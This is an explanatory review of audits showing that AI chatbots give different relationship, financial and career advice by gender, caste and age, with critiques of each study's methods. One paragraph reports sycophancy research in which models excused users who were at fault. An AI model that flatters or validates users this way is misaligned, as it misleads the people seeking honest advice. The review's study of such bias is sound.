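In the intimate conflicts, the models put the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. Answers to men also scored 0.40 higher on severity and had 3.3 more punitive words, and lecturing took up 14 percentage points more of their length. Answers to women had 1.3 more therapeutic words, and empathy took up 9 percentage points more of their length. All six differences were in the same direction for all ten models.

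The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, whose gap in full blame was close to the average.

| GPT-5.4's answers | Intimate: men | Intimate: women | Public: men | Public: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | 4.98 | 3.84 | 3.99 | 3.12 |
| Therapeutic words | 1.20 | 1.98 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.07 | 2.66 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Empathy with the narrator | 9.6% | 15.5% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
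| Instruction or lecturing | 69.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| Full blame | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |

The gap may mean that the models are too easy on women rather than too hard on men, since the narrators had clearly crossed a line and full blame is often the right answer. A woman who is told that insecurity led her to invade her boyfriend's privacy has less reason to stop, which is bad for him and possibly for the relationship.

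Gemini, the judge, was given each narrator's gender, which could have biased its scores. When GPT-5.4 replaced it, 97.5% of the gaps kept the same direction, but the average gap in full blame for intimate conflicts rose to about 27 points. The direction of the bias is therefore more certain than its size. Three people with backgrounds in sociology also compared 200 pairs of answers without being told the narrator's gender. Gemini's scores matched their majority view 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

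The gaps were smaller in public conflicts, at about 6 points for full blame and 9 for lecturing, and severity barely differed. Individual answers could still differ widely. In one scenario, a truck driver pretends to have shaking hands to get another driver to reverse along a cliff road. When the truck driver was a woman, Kimi 2.5 praised her "masterclass in de-escalation under pressure", but when he was a man, it told him that his manipulation was a problem. This pair was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often answers differ this much.

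### Model size, post-training and reasoning

Si and colleagues also tested seven small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each version put the full blame on men than on women. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Qwen3 version | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.3 | 11.4 |
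| 1.7 billion | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 4 billion | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 25.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 billion, before post-training | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| 4 billion, trained to follow instructions | 25.6 | 12.9 |
| 4 billion, trained to reason step by step | 38.4 | 6.7 |

The researchers conclude that larger models are more biased, and the results for intimate conflicts support this. In public conflicts, however, the gap in full blame disappeared in larger models, but the gap in lecturing widened. Size also doesn't explain the differences between the main models. Qwen3.5 had a gap of 18.0 points in intimate conflicts, compared with 32.5 for the older Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters.

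In intimate conflicts, post-training more than tripled the gap between how often the model fully blamed men and women. The model rarely blamed anyone fully before post-training, which left less room for a gap, but this only partly explains the increase. Men's odds of being fully blamed were about 1.8 times as high as women's before post-training and 3.1 times as high after it. They were 5.1 times as high in the version that reasons step by step before answering, so the extra reasoning didn't correct the bias. In public conflicts, that version had a smaller gap than the one trained only to follow instructions.

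### Whose gender matters?

The intimate requests in GAMA-Bench change the partner's gender along with the narrator's, so a model could be harsher on men, more protective of girlfriends, or both. The public requests change only the narrator's gender, which may be one reason their gaps are smaller.

Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female poster and other party. Four models then judged whether the poster was to blame.

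Making the poster a woman reduced the poster's odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman had a much larger effect, multiplying the poster's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted the degree would justify the cost. All four models judged him not at fault when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

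Swapping one person's gender changed the verdict in 5% to 19% of comparisons, a smaller effect than those odds suggest. Between 64% and 73% of the changed verdicts favoured the woman. Most conflicts were clear enough that gender made no difference.

Some of the harsher verdicts were also closer to those of Reddit's readers. Readers had blamed the poster in 44% of the cases where Llama switched to blaming the poster because the other person was a woman, compared with 17% of the cases where its verdict stayed the same. In the switched cases where readers had blamed the poster, Llama's mistake was to excuse the same behaviour towards a man.

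### Earlier studies

Older models also tended to side with women. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, wrote 29 short disagreements between married couples about topics such as childcare, chores and money. They filled in men's, women's or gender-neutral names, then made 13 models choose who was right. All 13 favoured women over people with neutral names, and people with neutral names over men.

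In disputes between a woman and a man, GPT-4o sided with the woman about 60% of the time, and OpenAI's older text-davinci-002, the most biased model, did so about 82% of the time. These percentages are converted from the study's bias score. An unbiased model would side with the woman 50% of the time, because each name appeared on both sides of the dispute.

Levy and colleagues suggest that safety training reduces the bias, since OpenAI's newer models showed less of it than its older ones. This seems to conflict with the Qwen results, but neither comparison isolates the effect of safety training. OpenAI's models differed in other ways too, and Llama 3 was more biased than the Llama 2 model of the same size, although both had safety training.

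*Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (Bajaj, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 908 pairs of short stories. In one pair, a student watches a study video and then gets distracted by other videos. GPT-3.5 Turbo called this immoral when the student was Andrew but not when the student was Lily. Depending on the model, judgements differed by gender in 6% to 24% of pairs, and 63% to 88% of those differences favoured the female character. For most of the models, relationship stories produced more differences than stories about work or family.

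The researchers selected the stories from about 166,000 scenarios by looking for ones that GPT-3.5 was likely to judge differently by gender. The percentages are therefore good evidence of the bias's direction, but not of how common it is.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. Its ELEPHANT test includes 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers were at fault according to the top comment. On average, eight models excused the writer in 42% of these posts. They were more likely than average to recognise the fault when the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and to miss it when it mentioned a husband or boyfriend.

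This is weaker evidence than a gender swap, because people with wives and people with husbands may post about different conflicts, and the word "husband" doesn't establish that the writer is a woman. The later study by Sharma and colleagues avoids both problems by changing the genders within the same post. None of these audits tests what people do after reading the answer.

### Blame for men and care for women

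Models suggest lower salaries to women but take their side in arguments. These can both come from the stereotype that women are warm, caring and in need of protection, while men are capable and in charge. Under this stereotype, the man is responsible when something goes wrong because he is supposedly in charge. The woman's bad behaviour needs a sympathetic explanation because she is supposedly caring by nature, and looking after the children seems to be her job for the same reason. Psychologists call the protective side of this stereotype benevolent sexism.

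In *Reinforcing intensive motherhood* (Xiu, Sun and Zhang, 2025), a study in *PLoS ONE*, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 rated 69 statements about looking after an infant, such as feeding and settling the child to sleep. They rated how far each task was the caregiver's responsibility, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 92.09 for mothers, 90.83 for a parent of unstated gender and 88.72 for fathers.

The 3.4-point gap between mothers and fathers is statistically significant but small, and a parent reading a single answer probably wouldn't notice it. Fathers scored significantly below the unspecified parent, while mothers didn't score significantly above it. The gap therefore seems to come from lower expectations of fathers rather than higher expectations of mothers. The models also averaged 6.73 out of 7 on a questionnaire about support for gender equality, so asking a model about equality wouldn't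 reveal the gap.

Born and colleagues found that job advice follows the same division of roles, and dating advice can follow it too. In an example from Staab and colleagues, a user whose date has suggested splitting the bill asks how to express their own preference. Two of Grok-4's three answers to a man assumed that he wanted to pay, while all three answers to a woman assumed that she wanted the other person to pay.

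Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence for a link between the stereotype and blame. They had the models rate the other person in each conflict on a ten-point scale. All four models rated women as more vulnerable, more harmed and more in need of protection than men, and as having less control over the situation. The differences were modest, at about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

A single stereotype doesn't explain all of these findings, though. Ratings of sympathy and reasonableness predicted the changes in verdict more consistently than ratings of vulnerability and protection did. The preference for women was also weaker in family conflicts and, for two of the models, stronger in conflicts about housework. If the models had applied the stereotype that housework is a woman's duty, they might have blamed women more for neglecting it. In the traditional marriages that Levy and colleagues described,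 models often sided with the partner in the wife's role, for example when the other partner insisted that she stay at home with the children. This looks more like support for equality than for traditional roles.

Newer models also differ from one another. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.00 for abusing a man and 1.48 for abusing a woman, but 7.00 for torturing either. GPT-5.5 rated both abuse and torture as much more acceptable when the victim was a man.

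Three of the ten models showed no gender gap. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. Such extreme answers could hide a bias that a less extreme question would reveal. The scenario is also so far from ordinary life that the results are weak evidence of how any of these models would advise someone after an argument.

### Does the risk of violence justify the difference?

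Women are much more likely than men to be killed or seriously injured by a partner. A model might therefore be right to give a stronger warning to a man who has grabbed his girlfriend's arm than to a woman who has grabbed her boyfriend's.

GAMA-Bench partly tests this argument, because four of its five types of intimate conflict don't centre on violence. The table shows how much higher the scores were for men, averaged across the ten models.

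| Type of conflict | Full blame (points) | Severity (1–5) | Punitive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of privacy | 26.0 | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Interference with a career | 23.2 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| Emotional blackmail | 22.8 | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Control of money | 21.1 | 0.39 | 3.3 |
| Minor violence | 19.1 | 0.49 | 4.2 |

The last row gives the argument some support, since violence had the largest gaps in severity and punitive words. But most of the severity gap remained in cases without violence, and the gap in full blame was largest for invasion of privacy.

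The risk of violence might justify judging men and women differently in conflicts over privacy and money. Reading a partner's messages or controlling their spending can be part of a pattern of control that later becomes physical, and that pattern may be more dangerous when the controlling partner is a man. If this explained the results, the gaps should be largest for the most serious misconduct, but Si and colleagues found that they tended to shrink as severity increased. This isn't conclusive, because when a model blames nearly everyone for serious misconduct, the gap between men and women has to be small.

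When Sharma and colleagues excluded all posts about romantic partners, making the other person a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by about 2 to 4. Partner violence can't explain harsher verdicts in disputes between friends or siblings.

The argument also justifies only a stronger safety warning, because danger doesn't change who was at fault. A man and a woman who secretly read a partner's messages have done the same thing, and a model could blame them equally while adding a warning where the risk is higher. It could also ask about earlier threats or violence, which would indicate the danger better than gender alone.

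Models that rely on gender can also harm male victims. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) tested four models on 475 posts and concluded that men abused by women may need to provide stronger evidence before a model recognises the abuse. The study is small and didn't compare the models' answers with experts' judgements. If the finding holds, a chatbot could be less likely to tell a boy whose girlfriend hits him that he should get help.

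### Same-sex couples, leaving a partner and teenagers

There is little evidence on same-sex couples. GAMA-Bench includes only couples of a man and a woman. Bajaj and colleagues tried changing only one character's gender in a story about a date, but the models based their explanations on the couple's "apparent homosexuality", so the researchers swapped both genders instead. The models' reaction is itself a sign of bias. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) found that models tend to assume couples are heterosexual, which could lead a chatbot to misread a question about a same-sex partner.

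The four versions Sharma and colleagues used include pairs of men and pairs of women. Their estimates imply that the odds of blaming the poster were 2 to 6 times as high when both people were women as when both were men. But about 60% of the posts weren't about romantic partners, so this isn't a reliable estimate for same-sex couples.

Models seem more cautious than people on Reddit about advising someone to leave a partner. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) examined 153 posts about problems such as abuse and infidelity, in which at least 70% of the comments analysed leaned towards leaving. The top comments scored 0.87 on a ratio of how strongly advice favoured leaving, while four models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that questions about romantic relationships drew more advice limited to coping or reflecting than questions on other topics did.

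Reddit isn't a perfect standard, because its commenters hear one side of the story and don't live with the consequences. But the models' caution is harder to defend when someone describes clear abuse. Neither study reports whether models are quicker to advise women than men to leave, so the direction of any gender bias in this advice is unknown.

None of these studies tests advice to users under 18, even though nearly a third of the children in Thorn's survey had discussed romantic feelings or relationships with a chatbot. Levy and colleagues study only married couples, and reviewers checked that GAMA-Bench's intimate scenarios were plausible for adults. A 15-year-old whose boyfriend demands her phone password may have no earlier relationship to compare this one with, and she may see him at school every day. Si and colleagues could adapt their method to such cases fairly easily by writing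 new scenarios about teenagers and stating the narrator's age as well as gender.

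## Advice on saving, investing and borrowing

How much someone should save or invest depends on how much money they already have, but people often leave that out when they ask a chatbot, so the model has to estimate it. If its estimate is lower for a woman than for a man, the two can get different advice, even if the model would give them the same advice when told they had the same amount of money.

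*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) recorded the guess and the result of the advice separately. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered the same request for financial advice from 31,734 invented people in India, once each. The basic set varied their gender, age, education, employment and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The caste set added caste, and the district set named one of 777 districts and made everyone 25 years old.

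In each answer, GPT-4o estimated the person's wealth, monthly income and savings, gave its advice, and estimated what the person would have after following it. Mahajan adds the three amounts together and calls the sum "total resources". The measure is crude because it mixes monthly income with accumulated wealth. The later estimate is only the model's forecast, since no real person followed the advice.

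### The gap before any advice

The amounts below are averages in thousands of rupees.

| Set | Women before | Men before | Gap | Women after | Men after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 165.4 | 264.7 | 60.1% | 263.6 | 386.9 | 46.8% |
| Caste | 111.4 | 189.2 | 69.9% | 199.2 | 297.7 | 49.4% |
| District | 23.0 | 23.6 | 2.5% | 70.2 | 75.7 | 7.9% |

In the basic set, men started 99,300 rupees ahead and finished 123,300 ahead, so about four-fifths of the final gap came from the guess. Women's resources grew faster in percentage terms (59% against 46%), so the percentage gap shrank even though the gap in rupees widened.

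The guess about how much money a user has may partly reflect real averages. Mahajan notes that higher estimates for men fit the evidence from Indian surveys. That would make it statistical discrimination, which users could avoid by stating the amount themselves.

The 60.1% figure is less reliable than it appears. Another table in the same paper gives different averages for the basic set, which work out to gaps of about 48% before the advice and 38% after it. The gaps between medians are smaller, at 8% before and 20% after. Some elderly personas with large fortunes pull the averages up.

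### Young adults and the district effect

Naming a district seems to remove most of the gap, and Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when it doesn't know where someone lives. But the people in the district set were all 25, while the other two sets included people as old as 70. The next table shows how much higher the men's figures were than the women's among people of the same age.

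| Age and set | Total resources before | Total resources after | Monthly income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, basic | −5.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| 18, caste | −9.2% | −2.0% | 3.6% |
| 25, basic | −3.6% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| 25, caste | −1.0% | 2.6% | 12.2% |
| 25, district | 2.5% | 7.9% | 19.4% |
| 70, basic | 54.2% | 48.7% | 34.3% |

Among 25-year-olds, the gap after advice was 3.6% when no district was named and 7.9% when one was. The sets differ in a few other ways, but there is no sign here that naming a district made the model fairer. The large gaps in the other sets come mainly from older people.

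The 7.9% gap is between women and men of the same age. The paper's other table implies a gap of about 47% for the district set, but the women's average there seems to include 18-year-olds, for whom the model predicts less money, while the men were all 25.

The model's estimates of starting resources are similar for young women and men. The consistent gap is in forecast income, which was 12% to 19% higher for men at 25 in all three sets. Men's starting incomes at that age ranged from 0.7% lower than women's to 7.5% higher. The evidence at 18 is weaker, because the income gap nearly disappeared in the caste set, which had five times as many 18-year-olds as the basic set.

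### Caste

Indian officials sort people into broad categories for policies that address caste disadvantage. Scheduled Castes are groups historically treated as untouchable, Scheduled Tribes are mostly indigenous communities, and Other Backward Classes are other disadvantaged groups. Everyone else is in the General category.

With gender, age, education, employment and residence held equal, total resources after advice were 72,600 rupees (about a quarter) lower for Other Backward Classes than for the General category. They were 114,000 rupees lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribes (about 40% in both cases). Just over three-quarters of each gap was already present in the guess.

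People who gave no caste got almost the same estimates as people in the General category. The model's default Indian therefore seems to be from a relatively advantaged caste.

The advice also differed in how often it mentioned government schemes, which came up in 34% of answers to the General category, 71% of those to Scheduled Castes and 74% of those to Scheduled Tribes. Some of this difference may be helpful, since eligibility for some Indian schemes depends on caste. Investment came up in at least 96% of answers to every group.

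### Cautious saving for women, investment for men

Mahajan also had a model judge compare the advice given to matching women and men. The judge found that GPT-4o steered men towards investing, starting businesses and professional networks, and women towards cautious saving, self-help groups, working from home and basic financial literacy. In one pair, the man was advised to make a small monthly payment into a mutual fund, while the woman was advised to consider a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme.

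The judge found bias in a suspiciously high share of the pairs in the basic set, about 96%. The audit collected only one answer per person, so it can't show how many of these differences are due to chance. Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 97% of 200 cases, but they couldn't separate bias from chance either.

Keyword counts support only part of the judge's description. Words for riskier assets, such as shares, appeared in 43% of answers to men and 34% of answers to women in the district set, and in 51% and 44% in the caste set. In the basic set, words about financial literacy were about equally common in answers to men and women, but GPT-4o may have differed in what it told them to learn. For example, it suggested basic literacy and numeracy to one woman and simple investment options to the matching man.

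The evidence on business is weaker. The word list that included "business" also included words like "job" and "income", and nearly every answer matched it. In one published example, the woman was advised to consider a loan to start a small business, while the man was pointed to a public employment scheme.

### Investment advice in other countries

Mahajan identifies a Norwegian study, *The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026), as the closest earlier work. Foltyn and Olsson sent investment questions to 33 models from five companies, changing only "man" to "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds than men. The gap appeared across companies and model generations but shrank when the models had more information about the investor.

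Invented requests can't show whether women and men ask different questions. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on requests that 1,000 American adults wrote themselves. The researchers took the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". A woman's request with a female label led to 1.50 points less in diversified share funds than a man's request with a male label. The content of the requests accounted for 0.96 points of this difference, and the label for 0.54. Labels for race made no detectable difference.

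Only the effect of the label is bias in the strict sense. The rest of the difference in advice reflects the different questions men and women asked. Men mentioned stocks more often, while women more often mentioned debt and safe places to keep money. A model that responds to these differences is doing what people want, but what they ask for also depends on what they know. Requests from people who had answered at least one financial literacy question wrong also led to advice to put less money in shares.

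No user could notice a difference of 0.54 points, since GPT-5.2's recommended share typically varied by about 6.5 points when the same request was repeated. Small differences can still add up. In a simulation in which people followed the advice throughout their working lives, women's requests led to $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at 60 than men's, a gap that includes the effect of the different questions they asked. The advice would also have moved most people closer to what economists recommend, with more emergency savings and more diversified investments than they have now.

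Newer models show little gender bias when they have the relevant facts. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), from Bond University in Australia, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 invented investors who stated their income, goal, time horizon and risk tolerance. The models chose portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. Risk tolerance and time horizon affected their choices most. Claude gave women slightly riskier portfolios than men (odds ratio 1.44). The other two models showed no detectable gender effect, though the test could have missed a small one.

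Gemini was slightly more cautious with Black, Hispanic and Asian investors. For one borderline investor, the estimated chance that it would recommend the boldest portfolio was 37% if he was White and 27% to 29% otherwise. But the choice of chatbot made a bigger difference. For the same White investor, the chance was 17% with Claude and 4% with GPT-5.5.

Older models also disagreed about whether women or men tolerate more financial risk. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) had five models score the risk tolerance of investors from ten countries. For cautious investors, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave women the higher score in eight countries, while DeepSeek-V3 gave men the higher score in eight.

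Cautious advice can also mean keeping more cash. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test in which seven chatbots advised a hypothetical earner with two children and an unemployed spouse. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds when the earner was a woman or African American.

### Human advisers and real choices

Human advisers can be biased in the same direction. In *Gender Differences in Pension Investment*, Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues (2026) gave Italian pension advisers descriptions of 25-year-old clients who differed only in gender. The advisers were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a share-focused portfolio to women than to men. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.8 points that Foltyn and Olsson found, because theirs measures how much money goes into shares, not how often an adviser recommends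 them.

In the Italian study, after the researchers told the advisers about the bias, the gender gap in real clients' choices shrank by about 60% over the next five months. The clients hadn't heard about the bias, so the most likely explanation is that their advisers had changed what they recommended.

Chatbots can also influence which investments people choose. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Neither chatbot treated users differently by gender, so the experiment did not measure the effect of gender bias.

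### What a cautious default can cost

Suppose that two people each save $100 a month. One uses a savings account that pays 3% a year, and the other uses a share fund that returns 7%. Both rates are assumptions, and real returns on shares vary greatly from year to year. With r as the monthly rate (the yearly rate divided by 12) and n as the number of months, the total is:

total = $100 × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) ÷ r

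| | After 5 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in | $6,000 | $36,000 |
| Savings account | $6,500 | $58,300 |
| Share fund | $7,200 | $122,000 |
| Share fund, if shares fall 40% at the end | $4,300 | $73,200 |

Over 30 years, the cautious saver ends up with about $64,000 less in the savings account than they would have had in the share fund. The share fund would be ahead even after a 40% fall at the end. Over five years, the share fund earns only about $700 more, and the same fall would leave the investor with less than they paid in. Shares are also a risk over 30 years, because a share fund that returned only 2% a year throughout would end up with about $49,300, less than the savings account.

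Most audits find gender gaps much smaller than the difference between investing only in shares and not investing in them at all. If a man puts 60% of his money into the share fund and a woman puts in 58.2%, he ends up with about $89,700 and she ends up with about $88,500, a difference of $1,200, or 1.3%. A woman who follows advice to use only a savings account loses far more. Curi and colleagues estimate that the Italian advisers' bias would leave women with 13.4% less at retirement on average.

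### Borrowing

There is much less evidence about advice on borrowing. In the basic set of the Indian audit, 29% of answers to women and 21% of answers to men used words about loans, credit or debt, but the counts don't distinguish advice to borrow from advice to repay.

Research on mortgages tests lending decisions rather than advice to borrowers. In *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, Bowen, Price and colleagues gave models loan applications that stated the applicant's race, income and credit score. According to *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, this research found that models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants.

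Student loans are often the first large debt a young person takes on, but no counterfactual audit seems to cover them. Electronic Specifier's *When AI talks student debt* informally compares several chatbots and includes a warning that Grok sometimes makes expensive private loans seem normal. It doesn't test whether the same chatbot gives different advice to different students.

### When different advice is justified

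Two people with the same monthly savings can need different advice. Someone who wants a house deposit in two years can't wait for shares to recover from a fall, while someone saving for retirement at 25 usually can. A parent whose children depend on one income needs more cash for emergencies than a single person with the same salary. Someone whose income barely covers the rent may have to sell investments when prices are low.

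Gender and caste are at best indirect clues to facts such as a client's risk tolerance and time horizon. The Italian advisers saw no meaningful difference in risk attitudes between the male and female clients, and the gap in advice remained after the researchers accounted for the advisers' beliefs. These findings weaken the defence that cautious advice to women reflects their tendency to dislike financial risk more than men do. Pension records also gave no sign that women had shorter time horizons.

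A chatbot can ask a user for their bank balance rather than guess it from their caste, which is linked to family wealth in India. It can also ask when they will need the money, who depends on their income and whether they could leave an investment alone after a large fall. The answers could easily reverse a recommendation based on group averages. A 22-year-old woman from a Scheduled Caste with a secure job and no dependants may have good reason to invest in shares for retirement, while a General-category man of the same age who needs his savings next year should probably keep them in the bank.

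## Audits that pose as teenagers and young adults

Few of the audits described so far have a teenager asking for help on their own behalf. In 2026, LLYC, a Spanish marketing and communications company, and Plan International, a children's rights organisation, published audits that do. Both found that chatbots give girls and boys different advice, which fits the academic research on careers and pay. However, LLYC's best-known figure isn't a fair comparison of girls and boys.

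### What LLYC tested

For *The illusion of AI, an uncomfortable reflection with a significant impact* (2026), the company LLYC asked language models 100 open questions while posing as users aged 16 to 20 or 21 to 25. The personas came from 12 countries, nine of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. The questions covered topics such as friendship, mental health, studies and love ("How can I get over a breakup?"). LLYC lists the models as GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3 8B.

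This produced 9,600 answers, which LLYC sorted into 34 themes by the words they contained. LLYC also collected 5,040 answers to 14 questions that called for a number or a category, such as an occupation. A third set of 954 answers went to ten profiles that LLYC created for one gender only, such as a feminist or an incel (a man who defines himself by his lack of romantic success and often blames women for it).

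The table shows some of the main differences.

| Advice or theme | More common for | How many times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | boys | 2 |
| Health careers | girls | 3 |
| Seeking outside reinforcement and support | girls | 3 |
| Listening better and showing more empathy | boys | 6 |
| Open communication with a partner | boys | 1.7 |
| Acting "normal" and other social pressure | boys | 1.4 |
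| Going to the gym or playing sport when upset | boys | up to 2 |

The career advice follows the usual gender stereotypes. In one example, a user asks whether they can earn money from something they love. The models' suggestions for a boy included graphic design and starting an online business, while they told a girl to make content about fashion and urban dance. LLYC's *El espejismo de la IA, un reflejo incómodo con alto impacto* (2026), the Spanish original, reports that the models steered women towards social sciences and health up to three times as often as men. The English translation leaves out health.

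The results on communication are less predictable. The models urged boys to listen and talk openly, which goes against the stereotype that feelings are a girl's concern but may rely on another stereotype, that boys don't listen. The models also encouraged boys to become affectionate fathers, yet described affection as a mother's quality three times as often as a father's.

LLYC interprets most of these differences as harmful to girls, though some could be worse for boys. It argues that telling girls to seek support makes them passive, but a girl who talks to a friend after a breakup may well be better off than a boy who only goes to the gym. Girls interested in science and technology also received answers up to 1,000 characters longer, with more warnings and advice on resilience. Such answers could discourage a girl or prepare her for a real problem, and their length doesn't show which.

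### How often the advice appears

A ratio doesn't show how common a piece of advice is. If models tell boys to listen better six times as often as they tell girls, the shares could be 60% and 10%, or 6% and 1%. LLYC gives percentages for only a few themes, including clothes and physical appearance. The table shows how often four of the models mentioned them.

| Model | Clothes: girls | Clothes: boys | Appearance: girls | Appearance: boys |
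|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 13% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10% | 7% | 21% | 23% |
| Llama 3 | 15% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| Mistral Small | 11% | 6% | 13% | 13% |

All four models mentioned clothes more often to girls than to boys, on average in about 12% of answers compared with 7.5%. If half of the 9,600 answers went to each gender, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But only Llama mentioned physical appearance clearly more often to girls, and GPT-5.1 and Grok mentioned it slightly more often to boys. This weakens LLYC's broader claim that chatbots put pressure on girls about their looks.

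The gap between boys and girls in references to physical activity varied with language. In Spanish-speaking countries, 21% of answers to boys and 10% of answers to girls mentioned physical activity. In the United States, the only English-speaking country included, the figures were 33% for boys and 27% for girls. The phrase "up to twice as often" is therefore misleading for English, although it is accurate for Spanish.

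### Missing answers and missing tests

Asking five models each question once for every combination of 12 countries, two age groups and two genders would produce 240 answers per question (5 × 12 × 2 × 2). LLYC has 96, which isn't divisible by five, so the models can't all have answered every question the same number of times.

The total could cover four models and count each pair of answers, one for a girl and one for a boy, only once (4 × 12 × 2 = 96). LLYC's explanation of the total mentions models, countries and ages but not gender. Gemini is also missing from a chart of which models treat girls and boys most differently, and the shares of the other four add up to 100%. The 14 narrower questions have 360 answers each, which isn't a whole number of complete sets either.

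LLYC reports no significance tests, margins of error or measure of how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same question again. These omissions matter less for results that pool thousands of answers, such as the one on clothes, than for results on single countries. For example, LLYC reports that models used the word "I" 68% more with girls than with boys in Colombia, and mentioned independence to girls in Chile 28% less than the global average. With 34 themes and 12 countries, 408 comparisons are possible, and about 20 would look statistically significant by chance.

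LLYC's report also shows signs of carelessness. It cites the *Nature* study of age and gender stereotypes by Guilbeault and colleagues for a claim that heavy AI use is associated with loneliness, which is a different subject. LLYC is also a communications firm publishing a report for International Women's Day, so it has an interest in memorable numbers. The numbers may still be right, but that interest is a reason to want the tests.

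### The 56% and 16% figures

LLYC's most quoted finding is that models label young women fragile or weak 56% of the time, almost four times the figure for boys. Both language versions describe the scenarios as identical. A diagram shows the 56% next to 16% for men, whom the models label resilient or invulnerable.

The men's figure seems to come from profiles that had no female equivalent. The diagram's four percentages for men (16%, 24%, 22% and 12%) also appear in a list of the most frequent biases in answers to male profiles. Those profiles included an incel, a man accused of harassment and a single father. LLYC describes its single-gender profiles as "not analogous between genders".

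The 56% figure for women probably comes from the female profiles, one of which described a victim of gender violence. Calling her vulnerable may be accurate. A man accused of harassment is in a different situation, so a model could describe the two differently without gender bias.

The percentages don't seem to measure the same thing either. The six biases listed for men add up to 101%, which is consistent with each being a rounded share of the biases found rather than of all answers. The four figures for women in the diagram add up to 142%, so they must have a different base. "Fragile" and "invulnerable" are also opposite labels, so even correct figures wouldn't show how often models call boys fragile. The 56% and 16% are therefore not a sound comparison of girls and boys.

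LLYC's press release, *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (2026), is less accurate than the report. It repeats the 56% without mentioning the profiles. It also claims that models tell women to seek external validation six times as often as men, but the report's figure is three times, and the six refers to boys' listening skills. Its claim that AI redirects 75% of women's vocations towards health and social sciences doesn't appear in the report. This may be a misreading of "three times", because if women get three such suggestions for every one that men get, they receive 75% of those suggestions, which doesn't mean that those suggestions make up 75% of all the suggestions women receive.

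The LLYC report found that fashion references were 48% more common in responses to women. Between 10% and 15% of responses to young women contained them in the four models above. In Rapid Growth Media's *Gender bias is embedded in AI that youths use*, an LLYC employee misstates the 48% figure as the share of responses to young women that contained unsolicited fashion advice.

### What Plan International found

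Plan International tested ChatGPT 5.3, surveyed about 100 young people on four continents and analysed a larger body of data on how young people use AI. The Finnish news outlet Demokraatti reported the results in *Selvitys* (2026). ChatGPT suggested jobs such as nurse and childcare worker to girls, and doctor or firefighter to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay.

In its advice on weight control, the model recommended light exercise such as walking and dancing more often to girls, and strength training and competitive sport more often to boys. It sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys.

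Europa Press' *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (2026), published the same day and apparently about the same audit, adds that when teenagers told ChatGPT they felt "sad and useless", it suggested music to girls and sport to boys. Bustos (2026), in *Detectan sexismo en ChatGPT con consejos laborales y salariales distintos*, also reports the differences in job and salary advice. Sisó (2026), in *Un nuevo informe revela sesgos de género en la IA*, mentions gaps in ChatGPT's protection of adolescents. These articles all describe one audit, so they don't confirm each other.

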